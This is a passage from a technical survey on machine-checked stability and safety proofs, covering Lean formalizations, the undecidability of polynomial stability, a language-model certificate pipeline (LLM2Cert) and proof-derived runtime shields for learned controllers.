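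The regrouping is the step that can fail. In the counterexample from the previous section, the filter 1 − ½q⁻¹, where q⁻¹ delays a signal by one step, turns e(t) = 2^(−t) into zero, so the inverse filter also returns 0. The inverse has coefficients g(k) = 2^(−k). At t = 0, each k contributes two terms to the double sum, 2^(−k)·2^k = 1 and −½·2^(−k)·2^(k+1) = −1. In the original order the sum is

(1 − 1) + (1 − 1) + (1 − 1) + … = 0.

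Grouped by total delay, the same terms give

1 + (−1 + 1) + (−1 + 1) + … = 1,

which is e(0). The order would not matter if the absolute values of the terms had a finite sum, but here they are all 1.

For bounded noise, with |e(t)| ≤ M, the absolute values add up to at most M·Σ|g(k)|·Σ|h(s)|, which is 3M for this filter, so Ljung's lemma holds without exception. The textbook assumes white noise with finite variance λ, and such noise can take arbitrarily large values, but its mean absolute value is at most √λ. By Tonelli's theorem, the expected value of an infinite sum of non-negative terms equals the sum of their expected values, so the sum of the absolute values has an expected value of at most √λ·Σ|g(k)|·Σ|h(s)|, or 3√λ here. Because this expected value is finite, the sum is finite with probability one at each time t. There are only countably many times, so with probability one the sum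 is finite at all of them, and Fubini's theorem then justifies the regrouping.

Tonelli's and Fubini's theorems were already in Mathlib, so Mejari and colleagues could repair the lemma without first developing the underlying theory. The argument needs only a single bound on the mean of |e(t)| that holds for all t, and doesn't use the textbook's assumptions that the noise values are independent and have zero mean.

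Lean also requires assumptions that are easier to overlook because they seem obvious. In another example by Mejari and colleagues, a system produces the output y = φθ from a known input φ and an unknown parameter θ, and the estimate of θ is y/φ. Division by zero gives 0 in Lean, so when φ = 0 the estimate is 0 whatever θ is. The theorem that the estimate is exact therefore needs the hypothesis φ ≠ 0. Engineers call the more general form of this condition persistent excitation, which requires an input to vary enough for the data to determine the parameters.

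## A Lean-checked proof that no algorithm decides stability

The stability proofs described so far all required a person or program to find a suitable function V. In 1976 the Russian mathematician Vladimir Arnold asked whether an algorithm could always decide if the equilibrium of an equation x′ = f(x) is stable, where f consists of polynomials of a fixed degree with rational coefficients. Results from 2026 show that no such algorithm exists. AI systems found the main arguments, and Lean has checked them.

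### Arnold's question

Stability is easy to decide for most equations that engineers meet. One replaces f near the equilibrium by its linear part, a matrix. If all eigenvalues of this matrix have negative real parts, the equilibrium is asymptotically stable, and if one has a positive real part, it is unstable. The test can be inconclusive when an eigenvalue has real part zero. For example, x′ = −x³ and x′ = x³ both have linear part zero, but the origin is stable for the first and unstable for the second.

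Arnold conjectured that no algorithm handles these remaining cases once the degree and dimension are high enough, and thought that dimension 3 might suffice. In the early 1990s da Costa and Doria proved a version of this conjecture for equations that may contain functions such as sines and exponentials. For polynomials, Ahmadi showed in *On the Difficulty of Deciding Asymptotic Stability of Cubic Homogeneous Vector Fields* (2011) that the problem is strongly NP-hard, which rules out a fast algorithm unless P = NP. In *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations* (2013), Ahmadi and Parrilo left open whether a slower algorithm exists.

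A type of yes-or-no question is decidable if a single program always stops with the correct answer. It is recursively enumerable if a single program stops exactly when the answer is yes. Whether a given program ever halts is recursively enumerable, because one can run it and wait, but Alan Turing proved that it is undecidable. Therefore no program can confirm every "no", because running such a program alongside the program being tested would always produce an answer.

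### A stable system without a polynomial Lyapunov function

The new proofs concern homogeneous systems, in which every term of f has the same degree. Such a system looks the same at every scale, so local and global asymptotic stability coincide. Liu and Fitzsimmons (2026), in *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field*, study this example:

x′ = 4x³ − x²y − 6xy² − y³

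y′ = x³ + 4x²y + xy² − 6y³

In terms of the distance r from the origin and the angle θ, the equations become

r′ = r³(−1 + 5 cos 2θ), θ′ = r².

The state circles the origin and moves outward wherever cos 2θ > 1/5, so its distance from the origin can grow by a factor of about 34 before it shrinks again. But the bracketed term averages −1 over a full turn, so each turn multiplies r by e^(−2π), about 0.002, and every trajectory converges to the origin.

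The function V = r²e^(−5 sin 2θ) proves this, since V′ = −2r²V. No polynomial can do the same. To see why, suppose that a homogeneous polynomial P of degree 2N is a Lyapunov function. Let p(θ) be its values on the unit circle, and let g = p′/(2Np). The requirement that P never increases becomes

w = 1 − 5 cos 2θ − g ≥ 0.

The mean of g over a turn is zero, because log p returns to its starting value, so w has mean 1. Since w is nonnegative, its Fourier coefficient for oscillation twice per turn has size at most its mean, 1. The same coefficient of g has size less than 1, whatever the degree of P. The coefficient of w + g must therefore have size less than 2, but w + g = 1 − 5 cos 2θ, whose coefficient has size 2.5, a contradiction. A further argument excludes nonhomogeneous polynomials. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Pro discovered the example, and Lean has checked the result.

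This ruled out one possible way to answer Arnold's question positively. For any fixed degree, quantifier elimination can decide whether a polynomial Lyapunov function exists. Ahmadi pointed out in the thesis *Algebraic Relaxations and Hardness Results in Polynomial Optimization and Lyapunov Analysis* (2012) that stability would be decidable for any class of systems in which every stable system had such a function, with a computable bound on its degree. For the example above, a search through ever higher degrees would never end.

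### A search that ends only when the system is stable

Fractions work where polynomials fail. Ahmadi and El Khadir proved in *On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields* (2018) that a homogeneous system is asymptotically stable exactly when it has a Lyapunov function of the form

V(x) = p(x)/(x₁² + … + xₙ²)^r,

where p is a homogeneous polynomial of degree 2r + 2. Shevchenko, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable*, use this to define a search. Start with r = 0 and use quantifier elimination to decide whether some choice of coefficients makes V positive and V′ negative on the unit sphere. If not, try r = 1, then r = 2, and so on. The search ends if the system is stable and runs forever if it is not. Global asymptotic stability is therefore recursively enumerable for homogeneous systems.

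The main theorem is that asymptotic stability of the origin is undecidable for homogeneous polynomial systems x′ = f(x) of every odd degree from three up, in all sufficiently large dimensions. The other degrees are easy. In degree one, the eigenvalues determine stability. In even degrees, f(−x) = f(x), so the mirror image of any trajectory, run backward in time, is also a trajectory. If one trajectory converges to the origin, another leaves it, so the origin cannot be asymptotically stable.

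The theorem also means that no algorithm can compute, from a system's coefficients, a bound on how far the search must go, because such a bound would turn the search into a decision algorithm. If the search has failed up to r = 1,000, the system may be unstable, or it may be stable but need a larger r.

The same limit applies to proof assistants. A program could generate all Lean proofs one by one and stop if it found a proof that a given system is not globally asymptotically stable. Assuming that Lean proves no false statements of this kind, the program must run forever on some systems that are not globally asymptotically stable, since otherwise the "no" answers would be recursively enumerable. So some homogeneous cubic systems are not globally asymptotically stable, but no Lean proof can show it. When a homogeneous cubic system is globally asymptotically stable, a proof always exists, because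 the inequalities for V are strict and p can be chosen with rational coefficients.

No known search can even confirm Lyapunov stability for every stable system. Shevchenko and colleagues note that such a search may not exist, even for cubic homogeneous systems.

### How far the limits reach

A tool can still check a proposed polynomial V, in principle by quantifier elimination. The theorem of Shevchenko and colleagues also leaves open whether an algorithm exists for systems with few variables, because its dimension is very large. They do not compute that dimension. Korda (2026) showed in *Lyapunov stability of polynomial vector fields is undecidable* that Lyapunov stability is undecidable in dimension 5 and decidable for homogeneous systems in the plane. Dimensions 3 and 4 remain open.

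Global stability remains undecidable even when the linear part is stable. A supplement to Korda's paper considers systems x′ = F(x) − x, where F is homogeneous of high odd degree. The linear part, −x, makes the origin locally asymptotically stable, but no algorithm can decide whether all trajectories converge to it.

### A computer inside a differential equation

Korda's proof fixes a simple program for which halting is undecidable and constructs, for each input n, a homogeneous system that is Lyapunov stable exactly when the program halts on n. The direction of the system's state simulates the program, and the state's distance from the origin records an output. Stability then means that the total output stays below a single bound for every starting state.

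Many starting states do not encode a valid stage of the computation, and running from one of them must not by itself produce unlimited output. The system therefore runs the program with a step limit and restarts it with a larger limit whenever the current one is reached. Each restart adds to the output and erases everything except the limit. If the program halts after T steps, the limit is large enough after at most T + 1 restarts, whatever the starting state. If the program never halts, one trajectory restarts forever and its output grows without bound.

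A differential equation also needs a way to overwrite a stored value b with a new value z. The linear equation b′ = z − b multiplies the initial error by e^(−t), which is not enough if that error can be arbitrarily large. Korda uses a cubic equation instead. In the simplest case, b′ = (z − b)³, the error at time t is less than 1/√(2t) from any starting value.

### From whole-number equations to vector fields

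Shevchenko and colleagues prove undecidability for asymptotic stability in a different way. They start from a theorem that Yuri Matiyasevich completed in 1970, building on work by Davis, Putnam and Robinson. The theorem provides a Diophantine equation (a polynomial equation to be solved in whole numbers) with a parameter e, which has a solution exactly when program number e halts.

The first step turns the existence of a solution into an average. Take the much simpler equation n² = c and the function

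D(φ) = the sum of 2^(−|n|) cos((n² − c)φ) over all whole numbers n.

Over a full turn of φ, each term averages to zero unless n² = c, in which case it is constant. For c = 4, the terms for n = 2 and n = −2 contribute ¼ each, so the average is ½. For c = 3, the average is zero. The actual proof applies the same principle with several angles, one for each condition that a solution must satisfy.

The proof then constructs a system of polynomial differential equations that computes such a function while its angles advance at constant speeds. The speeds are square roots of different primes, up to sign, which makes the average over time equal the average over all angles. The function contains infinite sums called theta functions, but these obey polynomial differential equations, so finitely many variables are enough. Only trajectories with suitable starting values compute the right function. To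 detect the others, the system includes tests whose long-run averages are all zero only if the computation is correct.

Further variables store running totals of the function and the tests. If program e never halts, all the totals stay near zero on some trajectory. If it halts, the totals go to infinity on every relevant trajectory. A reward function is positive when the totals are near zero and negative at infinity, so the highest possible long-run average reward is negative exactly when e halts.

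Finally, Shevchenko and colleagues wrap this system onto a sphere and build a homogeneous system whose direction follows the wrapped system. The reward sets the growth rate of the logarithm of the distance from the origin, as the bracket −1 + 5 cos 2θ did in the planar example. If every long-run average of the reward is negative, all trajectories converge to the origin. The origin is therefore globally asymptotically stable exactly when program e halts.

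The resulting system has a high degree, which a change of variables lowers to three. For x′ = −x⁵, the new variable y = x² obeys y′ = −2y³. For a system of degree five in two variables, the new variables y₁ = x₁², y₂ = x₁x₂ and y₃ = x₂² also obey cubic equations. But the new space also contains points with y₁y₃ ≠ y₂², which correspond to no values of x₁ and x₂. An extra term in the equations ensures that trajectories starting at these points don't affect whether the system is stable.

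### What Lean checked

According to Shevchenko and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra generated and formalized the original results on 26 July 2026. They then reworked the paper and extended it after Korda's preprint appeared in September. The formalization consists of two Lean libraries built on Mathlib. One contains the main theorem, and the other contains most of its consequences and a proof that Lyapunov stability is undecidable. The paper's only indication of their size is an audit of 29 declarations in the first and 454 in the second. All of these depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and the proofs have no gaps.

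The libraries represent a solution as a trajectory defined for all t ≥ 0, rather than on its maximal interval of existence. Their definitions of Lyapunov and local asymptotic stability require such a trajectory from every starting state near the origin. This avoids assuming a flow that may not exist. For x′ = x², for example, solutions that start at x > 0 blow up in finite time, so the definitions correctly classify the origin as unstable.

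The formalization takes a universal machine, a program that can run any other program, from Mathlib and compiles it into a simple machine with five registers. Much of the other mathematics needed its own formal proofs, which cover the required case of Matiyasevich's theorem, identities for theta functions, and a theorem by Dani and Smillie on the long-run behaviour of certain flows. The libraries also prove that a stable homogeneous system has a Lyapunov function. They replace quantifier elimination, which Mathlib lacks, with a certificate on a finite grid of points.

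Lean has not checked the paper's argument that excludes even degrees, its decision procedure for linear systems or its extension of the dimension-5 result to degree three. The formal reduction to degree three uses a separate algorithm for each dimension and degree, whereas the paper also proves that one algorithm can handle them all. Shevchenko and colleagues compared the formal and written statements of their main results by hand.

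Doll and Shames reported gaps in Mathlib in the same month as the first formalization. Those gaps did not prevent the formalization of this deep theorem, because an AI system could build what the proof needed. The new material is in a separate repository, so other Mathlib users do not get it automatically. Korda's paper came with a Lean proof that Lyapunov stability is undecidable, and Shevchenko and colleagues formalized the same construction again without reusing that proof's code.

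## LLM2Cert: certificates proposed by a language model and checked by solvers and Lean

No algorithm can decide stability in general, but checking a proposed certificate is much easier than finding one, and the proposal can come from an unreliable source. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) prompts a language model for a Lyapunov function or barrier certificate, and for a controller if the problem needs one. It then tries to prove every condition exactly, using SMT solvers where they work and Lean elsewhere.

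### From specification to verdict

The input is a specification with the equations, the region of interest, any limits on the controls, and a claim. The claim can be stability, convergence from a given set of starting states, the existence of an invariant set, or safety. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol generates formulas for a certificate and a controller. Software turns them into a list of proof obligations, one for each hypothesis of the theorem that links the certificate to the claim, and freezes the list. The model can then search for proofs or propose a different certificate, but cannot weaken what has to be proved.

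A quick test evaluates the obligations at about 5,000 sample states. If any state violates an obligation, the test rejects the candidate and the model receives the violating states as feedback. Passing the test does not prove that the obligations hold, since they may fail at states that were not sampled.

The solvers Z3, cvc5, Yices and dReal then have 30 seconds to look for a state that violates an obligation. If one of them reports that no such state exists (unsat), the obligation counts as proved. If they find a violation, the model has to propose a new certificate. If they run out of time or dReal returns δ-sat, the obligation goes to Lean. A few obligations go directly to Lean, such as the condition that V grows without bound in every direction, which can't be encoded for the solvers.

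In Lean, the model writes only the proof, while the statement and definitions stay fixed. An audit rejects proofs that contain gaps or use axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. After a failed attempt, the model receives the errors and tries again, for up to six rounds or 15 minutes per obligation. The system tries at most five certificates and runs for at most 40 minutes on each problem.

### Why δ-sat settles nothing

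No algorithm can decide in general whether some values satisfy a formula containing a sine. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, showed that a weaker question is decidable if every variable is bounded. One picks a small δ > 0 and relaxes the formula, so that f = 0 becomes |f| ≤ δ and, in effect, g ≥ 0 becomes g ≥ −δ. A δ-complete solver answers either unsat, meaning the original formula has no solution, or δ-sat, meaning the relaxed formula has one. If both are true, it may give either answer.

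An unsat answer is therefore exact. A δ-sat answer may come from a real violation or from a near miss, so it neither proves nor refutes the obligation.

Near an equilibrium, some states always satisfy the solver's relaxed condition without satisfying the exact one. For the damped oscillator in the first section, V′ = −V, and the solver must show that no state other than rest has V′ ≥ 0. The relaxed condition is V′ ≥ −δ, which holds wherever V ≤ δ. With δ = 0.001, this includes every state within about 0.026 of rest. A smaller δ shrinks this region but never removes it. *Towards Learning and Verifying Maximal Neural Lyapunov Functions* (2023) gives the same explanation for dReal's trouble at the origin.

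The usual workaround is to leave out a small ball around the origin. *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (2023) does this whenever it uses dReal, calls it common practice, and notes that Z3 does not need it. The excluded balls are not always tiny, with radii from 0.01 to 0.4 in the problems that Cao and colleagues collected from earlier papers.

A check that leaves out a ball around the origin can succeed even when the origin is unstable. For x′ = x/100 − x³ and V = x², the derivative V′ = 2x²(1/100 − x²) is negative wherever |x| > 0.1, so a check that leaves out |x| < 0.2 succeeds. But solutions that start near the origin move away toward 0.1 or −0.1. The system satisfies only ε-stability, which requires a suitable starting ball only for tolerances larger than ε. *Deductive Stability Proofs for Ordinary Differential Equations* also formalizes ε-stability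 in dL.

Some problems have a better solution that needs no proof assistant. *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions* (2023) considers a quadratic V with matrix P and an equation whose nonlinear part is g. The inequality to check is 2xᵀPg(x) ≤ r‖x‖², where r is a positive constant, and both sides are zero at the origin. By the mean value theorem, it is enough to show that 2‖P·Dg(x)‖ ≤ r, where Dg is the matrix of partial derivatives of g. The right side is now positive at the origin, and in one example dReal verified the inequality within a millisecond without excluding a ball around the origin. *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions* (2026) uses second derivatives for the same purpose. The 2023 method relies on a stable linear part, so it would not help with x′ = −x³.

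### A barrier with a cosine

Cao and colleagues illustrate their system with a safety problem:

x₁′ = x₂ + u₀

x₂′ = −0.3x₁ − 0.2(1 + cos x₁)x₂ − 0.1x₁³ + u₁

The state starts within 0.6 of the origin and must avoid the disc of radius 1 around (2, 2). Both controls must stay between −1 and 1. The model proposed

W = 1 − x₁² − x₂², u₀ = −x₁/(1 + x₁²), u₁ = −x₂/(1 + x₂²).

W has the opposite sign from the barriers in the first section. It is positive inside the unit circle, so it has to increase wherever a trajectory touches the circle. There are four obligations:

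1. The controls respect their limits. They do, because |x|/(1 + x²) is never more than ½.
2. W ≥ 0 at every starting state. There W is at least 1 − 0.36 = 0.64.
3. W < 0 at every unsafe state. These states are at least 2√2 − 1, or about 1.83, from the origin, so W is below −2.3.
4. W′ > 0 wherever W = 0.

cvc5 proved the first obligation, and Z3 the next two. The fourth contains cos x₁, which Z3 and Yices do not support. dReal does, but it needs bounded variables, and the problem is set on the whole plane. That left cvc5, which reached its 30-second limit.

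The Lean proof starts by rewriting the Lie derivative as

W′ = 2x₁²/(1 + x₁²) + 2x₂²/(1 + x₂²) + q·x₁x₂ + 0.4(1 + cos x₁)x₂²,

where q = −1.4 + 0.2x₁². On the unit circle neither x₁² nor x₂² exceeds 1, so both denominators are at most 2. The first two terms are therefore at least x₁² and x₂², which add up to 1. In the third term, q lies between −1.4 and −1.2, and |x₁x₂| is at most ½, so the term is at least −0.7. The last term cannot be negative because cos x₁ ≥ −1. Hence W′ ≥ 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. (The actual minimum is about 0.83, but any positive bound will do.)

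The model needed three attempts because of two errors that did not concern the mathematics. The first attempt used a lemma's name without its prefix, and the second misapplied a lemma that the system had suggested from Mathlib.

The example illustrates the method well, but it does not show that Lean was necessary. Both coordinates lie between −1 and 1 on the unit circle, so adding these bounds to the query would not change its meaning and would allow dReal to handle it. No state almost on the circle has W′ ≤ 0.001, so the relaxed query would have no solution, and a δ-complete solver, as Gao and colleagues define it, would have to answer unsat.

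### The benchmark

LLM2Cert's benchmark, DynaCertBench, has 105 problems. Cao and colleagues took 80 from earlier work, including Liu and Fitzsimmons' planar system, which has no polynomial Lyapunov function. They made another 11 by extending published problems and wrote 14 new ones with five to ten variables.

| Method | From earlier work (80) | Extended (11) | New (14) | All (105) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
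| One proposal, no feedback | 54 | 4 | 5 | 63 |
| SMT solvers only | 53 | 3 | 1 | 57 |
| Lean only | 57 | 2 | 1 | 60 |
| Full method | 66 | 7 | 8 | 81 |

The top row counts the problems that the full method solved without feedback, and is not a separate experiment. The full method had both solvers and Lean available, which is why this count can be higher than those in the two rows below it. Feedback then added 18 problems.

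Cao and colleagues also ran five earlier tools with the same 40-minute limit. Fifty-one of the problems were supported by at least one of these tools. The tools verified 19 of the 51 by their own standards, but only 11 of those results held under the strict conditions. Of the other eight, four relied on δ-sat answers, and four had certificates that were checked in floating-point arithmetic and failed an exact recheck. LLM2Cert verified 40 of the 51 but did not verify two that an earlier tool had verified.

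The comparison may favour the language model because many of the older problems have published certificates, which could have been in its training data. The model's success rate was 83% on those problems and 57% on the new ones. However, the new ones also have more variables, so the drop is only weak evidence of memorization.

The closest predecessor is *BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 100 safety problems with one to eight variables. In the accompanying system, one agent retrieves a similar solved problem, a second proposes a barrier, and a third tests it on samples and with SMT solvers. This raised the number of solved problems from 41 to 90 with Claude Sonnet 4, and from 17 to 46 with ChatGPT-4o. When the solvers could not handle a function, the verifier sometimes replaced it with a Taylor polynomial. Without a bound on the approximation error, such a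 result applies only to the approximate system. Many of the problems are fairly easy. Cao and colleagues kept only 32 of the 100 problems and rejected 54 as simplified or redundant, for example because the controller could cancel the nonlinear terms. Their system verified eight of the ten problems that Taheri and colleagues had left unsolved.

### What the failures mean

Of the 24 problems that LLM2Cert did not solve, ten ended when a request for a Lean proof timed out or the overall time limit expired. In six, the model never produced a certificate that the software could read. Three ended with unusable Lean output, three when Lean ran out of time, and one when it hit a rate limit. In the last, the model's output stated that it could not finish the proof. Most of these failures involved time or engineering, so a larger budget would probably help. In three of the runs, however, a confirmed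 counterexample showed that the certificate was wrong.

At least one problem is impossible as posed. Its equations are x₁′ = x₂ and x₂′ = x₁, the starting states are those with x₁ ≤ 0 and x₂ ≤ 0, and the unsafe states are those with x₁ > 0. The system is safe, because neither coordinate increases from any starting state. A barrier B must be nonnegative at the origin, which is a starting state, and negative at unsafe states arbitrarily close to it, so by continuity B is zero at the origin. The strict condition then requires B′ > 0 there, but the origin is an equilibrium, so B′ = 0 and no barrier can meet the conditions.

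### Time and repair

To compare solvers with Lean, Cao and colleagues rechecked the 81 certificates that the full method had verified, using solvers alone and Lean alone. This time they allowed up to 15 minutes per obligation.

| | Polynomial systems (41) | Other systems (40) | Mean time per verified system |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT solvers only | 41 | 18 | 3.7 seconds |
| Lean only | 30 | 34 | 579 seconds |

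Raising the solvers' time limit from 30 seconds to 15 minutes per obligation increased the number of verified certificates only from 58 to 59. The full method took an average of 119 seconds for verification, or 472 seconds including the search for a certificate.

Most of the improvement in proof repair came from showing the model Lean's error messages. In one test, the model tried to repair failed first proofs of 26 obligations. It repaired one when told only that the proof had failed, and 17 when given Lean's full output. It repaired 21 when the feedback was organized by error type, location and remaining goal, and included suggested lemmas from Mathlib. The mean time per obligation fell from 874 seconds to 491 and then 407, counting every unrepaired obligation as 900 seconds. The organized feedback used about 20% more tokens than the raw output.

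### What one has to trust

The 81 verified problems have 296 obligations, of which 253 rest on solver verdicts and 43 on Lean proofs. For 52 of the problems, including all the polynomial ones, no obligation went to Lean. The other 29 generally depend on solvers too, because a certificate is valid only if all its obligations hold. In these mixed cases, Lean can establish the safety or stability claim only if the solver verdicts are assumed correct.

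The system accepts an unsat result from any of the four solvers, so a bug in any of them could cause it to accept a false obligation. The trusted base also includes the software that translates each obligation for the solvers and Lean. A translation error could make a solver check a different statement from the one intended.

The Lean-only experiment shows how to reduce this dependence. It produced complete Lean proofs of the obligations for 64 of the 81 certificates without requiring trust in a solver, though it took much longer. Ten minutes of computing is a short wait for someone certifying a real machine. These proofs used Lean 4.32.2, which predates the August fixes to the kernel, so it would be sensible to recheck them.

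For the remaining polynomial problems, exact sums of squares could replace the solver verdicts. Cao and colleagues cite 2025 work by Devadze, Magron and Streif, who checked such certificates in the proof assistant Minlog. The library LeanCert turns numerical bounds into Lean proofs of inequalities on boxes, including ones that involve logarithms and similar functions. It might suit obligations with a clear margin, like the fourth one above. Close to an equilibrium, where the margin vanishes, numerical bounds alone have the same difficulty as dReal.

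### From the certificate to the motion

The obligations are statements about inequalities, so proving a claim about motion also requires a theorem that the inequalities imply it. Cao and colleagues proved these linking theorems in Lean. Machine-checking them prevents errors in this step, such as the missing condition V(0) = 0 that Tan and Platzer found in a published list.

The LLM2Cert appendix assumes that each initial state has exactly one trajectory, defined for all future time. This holds in the cosine example because ½x₂² + 0.15x₁² + 0.025x₁⁴ never increases, which keeps every solution bounded. But the benchmark also includes x′ = −x + x³ from the first section, which has solutions that go to infinity in finite time. A linking theorem that makes the assumption for every state on the line cannot be applied to this system, even though the claim concerns only initial states between −1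 and 1, from which solutions exist for all future time. It would be enough to assume existence for those initial states, and better to prove it.

For discrete-time systems, the convergence theorem in the appendix is false as written because it doesn't require the map to be continuous. The map in the earlier discussion of Lean that converges to 1 instead of 0 is a counterexample. Lean would not have accepted a proof of the false version, so the formal theorem must contain a condition that the written one omits. The omission doesn't affect the benchmark's two discrete-time stability problems, because their maps are polynomial and therefore continuous.

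The specifications also need checking. In three stability problems, V has to satisfy the conditions only on the part of a ball where no coordinate is negative. The linking theorem requires a neighbourhood of the origin, and this region is not one. In one of the three problems, x₃′ = −x₃ − 1.5x₂, so a trajectory with x₃ = 0 and x₂ > 0 immediately leaves the region, and the conditions are not checked outside it.

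### Other proofs written by AI

In LLM2Cert, the model's only task in Lean is to prove one inequality, whose statement it cannot change. AI systems did more in the 2026 formalizations of colliding bodies, noise filters and undecidability described earlier, but people have to check each formal statement in those projects. LLM2Cert uses software to generate the statements, so one careful review of that software can cover every problem, though people still have to review each specification. Cao and colleagues cite the general Lyapunov theorem of Doll and Shames as related work but present their own linking theorems, which add another separate set of stability definitions to Lean.

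## Learned controllers inside a proved safety envelope

The proof about the braking car can already cover a neural network that drives the car, even though the network may have millions of parameters and no readable logic. The hybrid program in that proof leaves open whether the car accelerates or brakes, and the claim holds for every sequence of choices. Any software may therefore choose, provided a small trusted program first checks each request against the controller's test. Engineers call the set of actions that the proof permits in each state a safety envelope, and a program that enforces it a shield.

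### One decision overruled

With the earlier numbers (braking at 5 m/s², acceleration at 2 m/s² and a decision every 0.1 seconds), a car at 20 metres per second may accelerate only if it is at least 42.814 metres from the line. If the network selects acceleration at 42.5 metres, the test fails and the shield brakes instead. Without the shield, the car would be 40.49 metres from the line a tenth of a second later and would need 40.80 metres to stop. Even with full braking from then on, it would cross the line at about 1.8 metres per second.

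After one braking step, the car moves at 19.5 metres per second and is 40.525 metres from the line. This is still 2.5 metres more than its stopping distance, because braking reduces the stopping distance by as much as the car travels. The margin required by the test shrinks as the car slows, and at 17.5 metres per second it is 2.46 metres, which is less than the 2.5 metres available. The network can therefore choose again after half a second of braking.

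This envelope is safe but crude because it allows only two actions. If the shield tested the requested acceleration instead of the maximum, it could permit any acceleration up to about 1.23 m/s² at 42.5 metres. The larger envelope needs its own proof, but the network and its training can stay the same.

### A runtime check derived from a proof

The shield checks the network's decisions, but the proof also assumes that the car moves as its equations describe. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives runtime checks for both the decisions and the physical model from a verified dL model. Its example is a water tank with level x and capacity m. At least once every ε seconds, a controller chooses a net inflow f between −1 and (m − x)/ε, so that the tank cannot overflow before the next decision.

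Checking x ≤ m while the tank runs would be useless as a safeguard, because the check fails only once the tank has overflowed. Checking the loop invariant can also be too late. If the car violates its stopping condition, for example, full braking no longer saves it. The useful question is whether the model can explain what the sensors report. In dL, the question becomes the formula

⟨α∗⟩ (x = x⁺)

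where α is the model, x stands for the earlier values of its variables and x⁺ for the later ones. The formula is true if the model has a run from the earlier state to the later one.

No controller could evaluate this formula quickly, since α contains choices and a differential equation. KeYmaera X therefore applies the axioms of dL to it in advance, as if trying to prove it. The proof cannot succeed, because the formula is false for some pairs of states. The arithmetic conditions left over at the end are the ones to check at runtime. For the tank they are

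−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε, x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺, x ≥ 0, x⁺ ≥ 0, 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε

where t is the time since the last decision. Deriving them by proof prevents slips that are easy to make by hand. The program contains the assignment t := 0, for example, which might suggest the condition t⁺ = 0, but the clock runs on after the assignment.

ModelPlex produces three kinds of checks, called monitors. A controller monitor tests a decision before it takes effect. With 99 litres in a 100-litre tank and ε = 2 seconds, it rejects any inflow above 0.5 litres per second. A model monitor compares successive measurements, so it can detect a leak or a stuck valve, but only after the fault occurs. A prediction monitor allows for a bounded error in the model. If the true flow may differ from the chosen flow by up to 0.1 litres per second, it permits a chosen inflow of at most 0.4 litres per second.

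Mitsch and Platzer point out that no guarantee is possible without a bound on how far the real system can deviate from the model. The monitors would still detect a deviation at the next measurement, but the fallback would only be a best effort.

### From real numbers to machine code

ModelPlex's conditions are stated over real numbers, as Platzer notes, so they still have to be translated into a program that a processor can run. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) presents a pipeline that carries the guarantee down to machine code. The resulting program calls the untrusted controller, checks its decision, substitutes the fallback if the decision fails the check, and then checks the motion.

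| Link | What the proof establishes | Prover |
|---|---|---|
| Model | every run of the model is safe | KeYmaera X |
| Model with monitors and fallback | the safety guarantee carries over to any outside controller | KeYmaera X |
| Proof checker | it accepts only true dL formulas, if the arithmetic facts are true | Isabelle/HOL |
| Machine arithmetic | whatever it reports as true or false is so for real numbers | Isabelle/HOL |
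| Program in the language CakeML | its behaviour matches the model with monitors | HOL4 |
| Machine code | it behaves like the CakeML program, unless it runs out of memory | HOL4 |

The program represents each real number by an interval that contains it, with 32-bit integers as endpoints. If a sum is too large for 32 bits, the program replaces it with a marker for infinity, which keeps the interval correct but makes it less informative. A comparison can be true, false or unknown. For example, if a distance lies between 54 and 56 millimetres, it is unknown whether the distance is at least 55. When the result is unknown, the program uses the fallback, which is always permitted.

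Bohrer and colleagues tried this on a small wheeled robot that must not hit obstacles. In the model, the robot may drive at any speed up to V if the distance ahead is at least εV, where ε is a time, and must otherwise stop. They measured time in milliseconds, speed in millimetres per second and distance in micrometres, so that speed times time gives a whole number of micrometres. With V = 250 mm/s and ε = 220 ms, the threshold is 55,000 µm, or 5.5 cm.

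One test used a controller designed to speed up near the obstacle. The fallback took over at a distance of about 4.6 centimetres, and the robot stopped at about 2.6. To avoid false alarms, the motion check requires only d ≥ v(ε − t), the invariant that the safety proof uses, rather than the exact distance that the equation predicts. Here d is the distance, v the speed and t the time since the last decision.

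The weakest part of the system is its sensing, which the proofs do not cover. The proof about the CakeML program assumes that each sensor reading is exact, but the robot's laser sensor could be off by 3 centimetres and detected obstacles only about 94% of the time. In the trials, a safety margin of about 3 centimetres compensated for the measurement error, but neither the margin nor the proof helps when the sensor misses an obstacle.

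A special-purpose prover is not enough for this pipeline. KeYmaera X has no theory of machine integers, and HOL4 had no theory of hybrid systems, so the team used Isabelle to connect them. They translated definitions from Isabelle to HOL4 by hand, and that translation must be trusted, along with a parser, the arithmetic solver and the drivers for the sensors and motors. A single general prover with all the necessary theories would remove the need for the translation. With these components trusted, the compiled checker rechecked the robot's proof in 6.5 seconds, whereas Bohrer and colleagues estimated that proofs of this kind would take days inside Isabelle.

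The project page *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* lists later work, including a 2019 system for robots that follow waypoints and a new foundation in constructive hybrid games, which covers more kinds of model.

### Learning the unknown parts of the model

In *The KeYmaera X Theorem Prover*, Mitsch (2018) reports that ModelPlex monitors became a basis for safe reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error. A fixed shield must allow for the worst case of every unknown quantity, which can make the controller more cautious than necessary. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* instead represents unknown quantities as symbols in the dL model. The proof uses only bounds on these quantities, which measurements tighten while the system runs.

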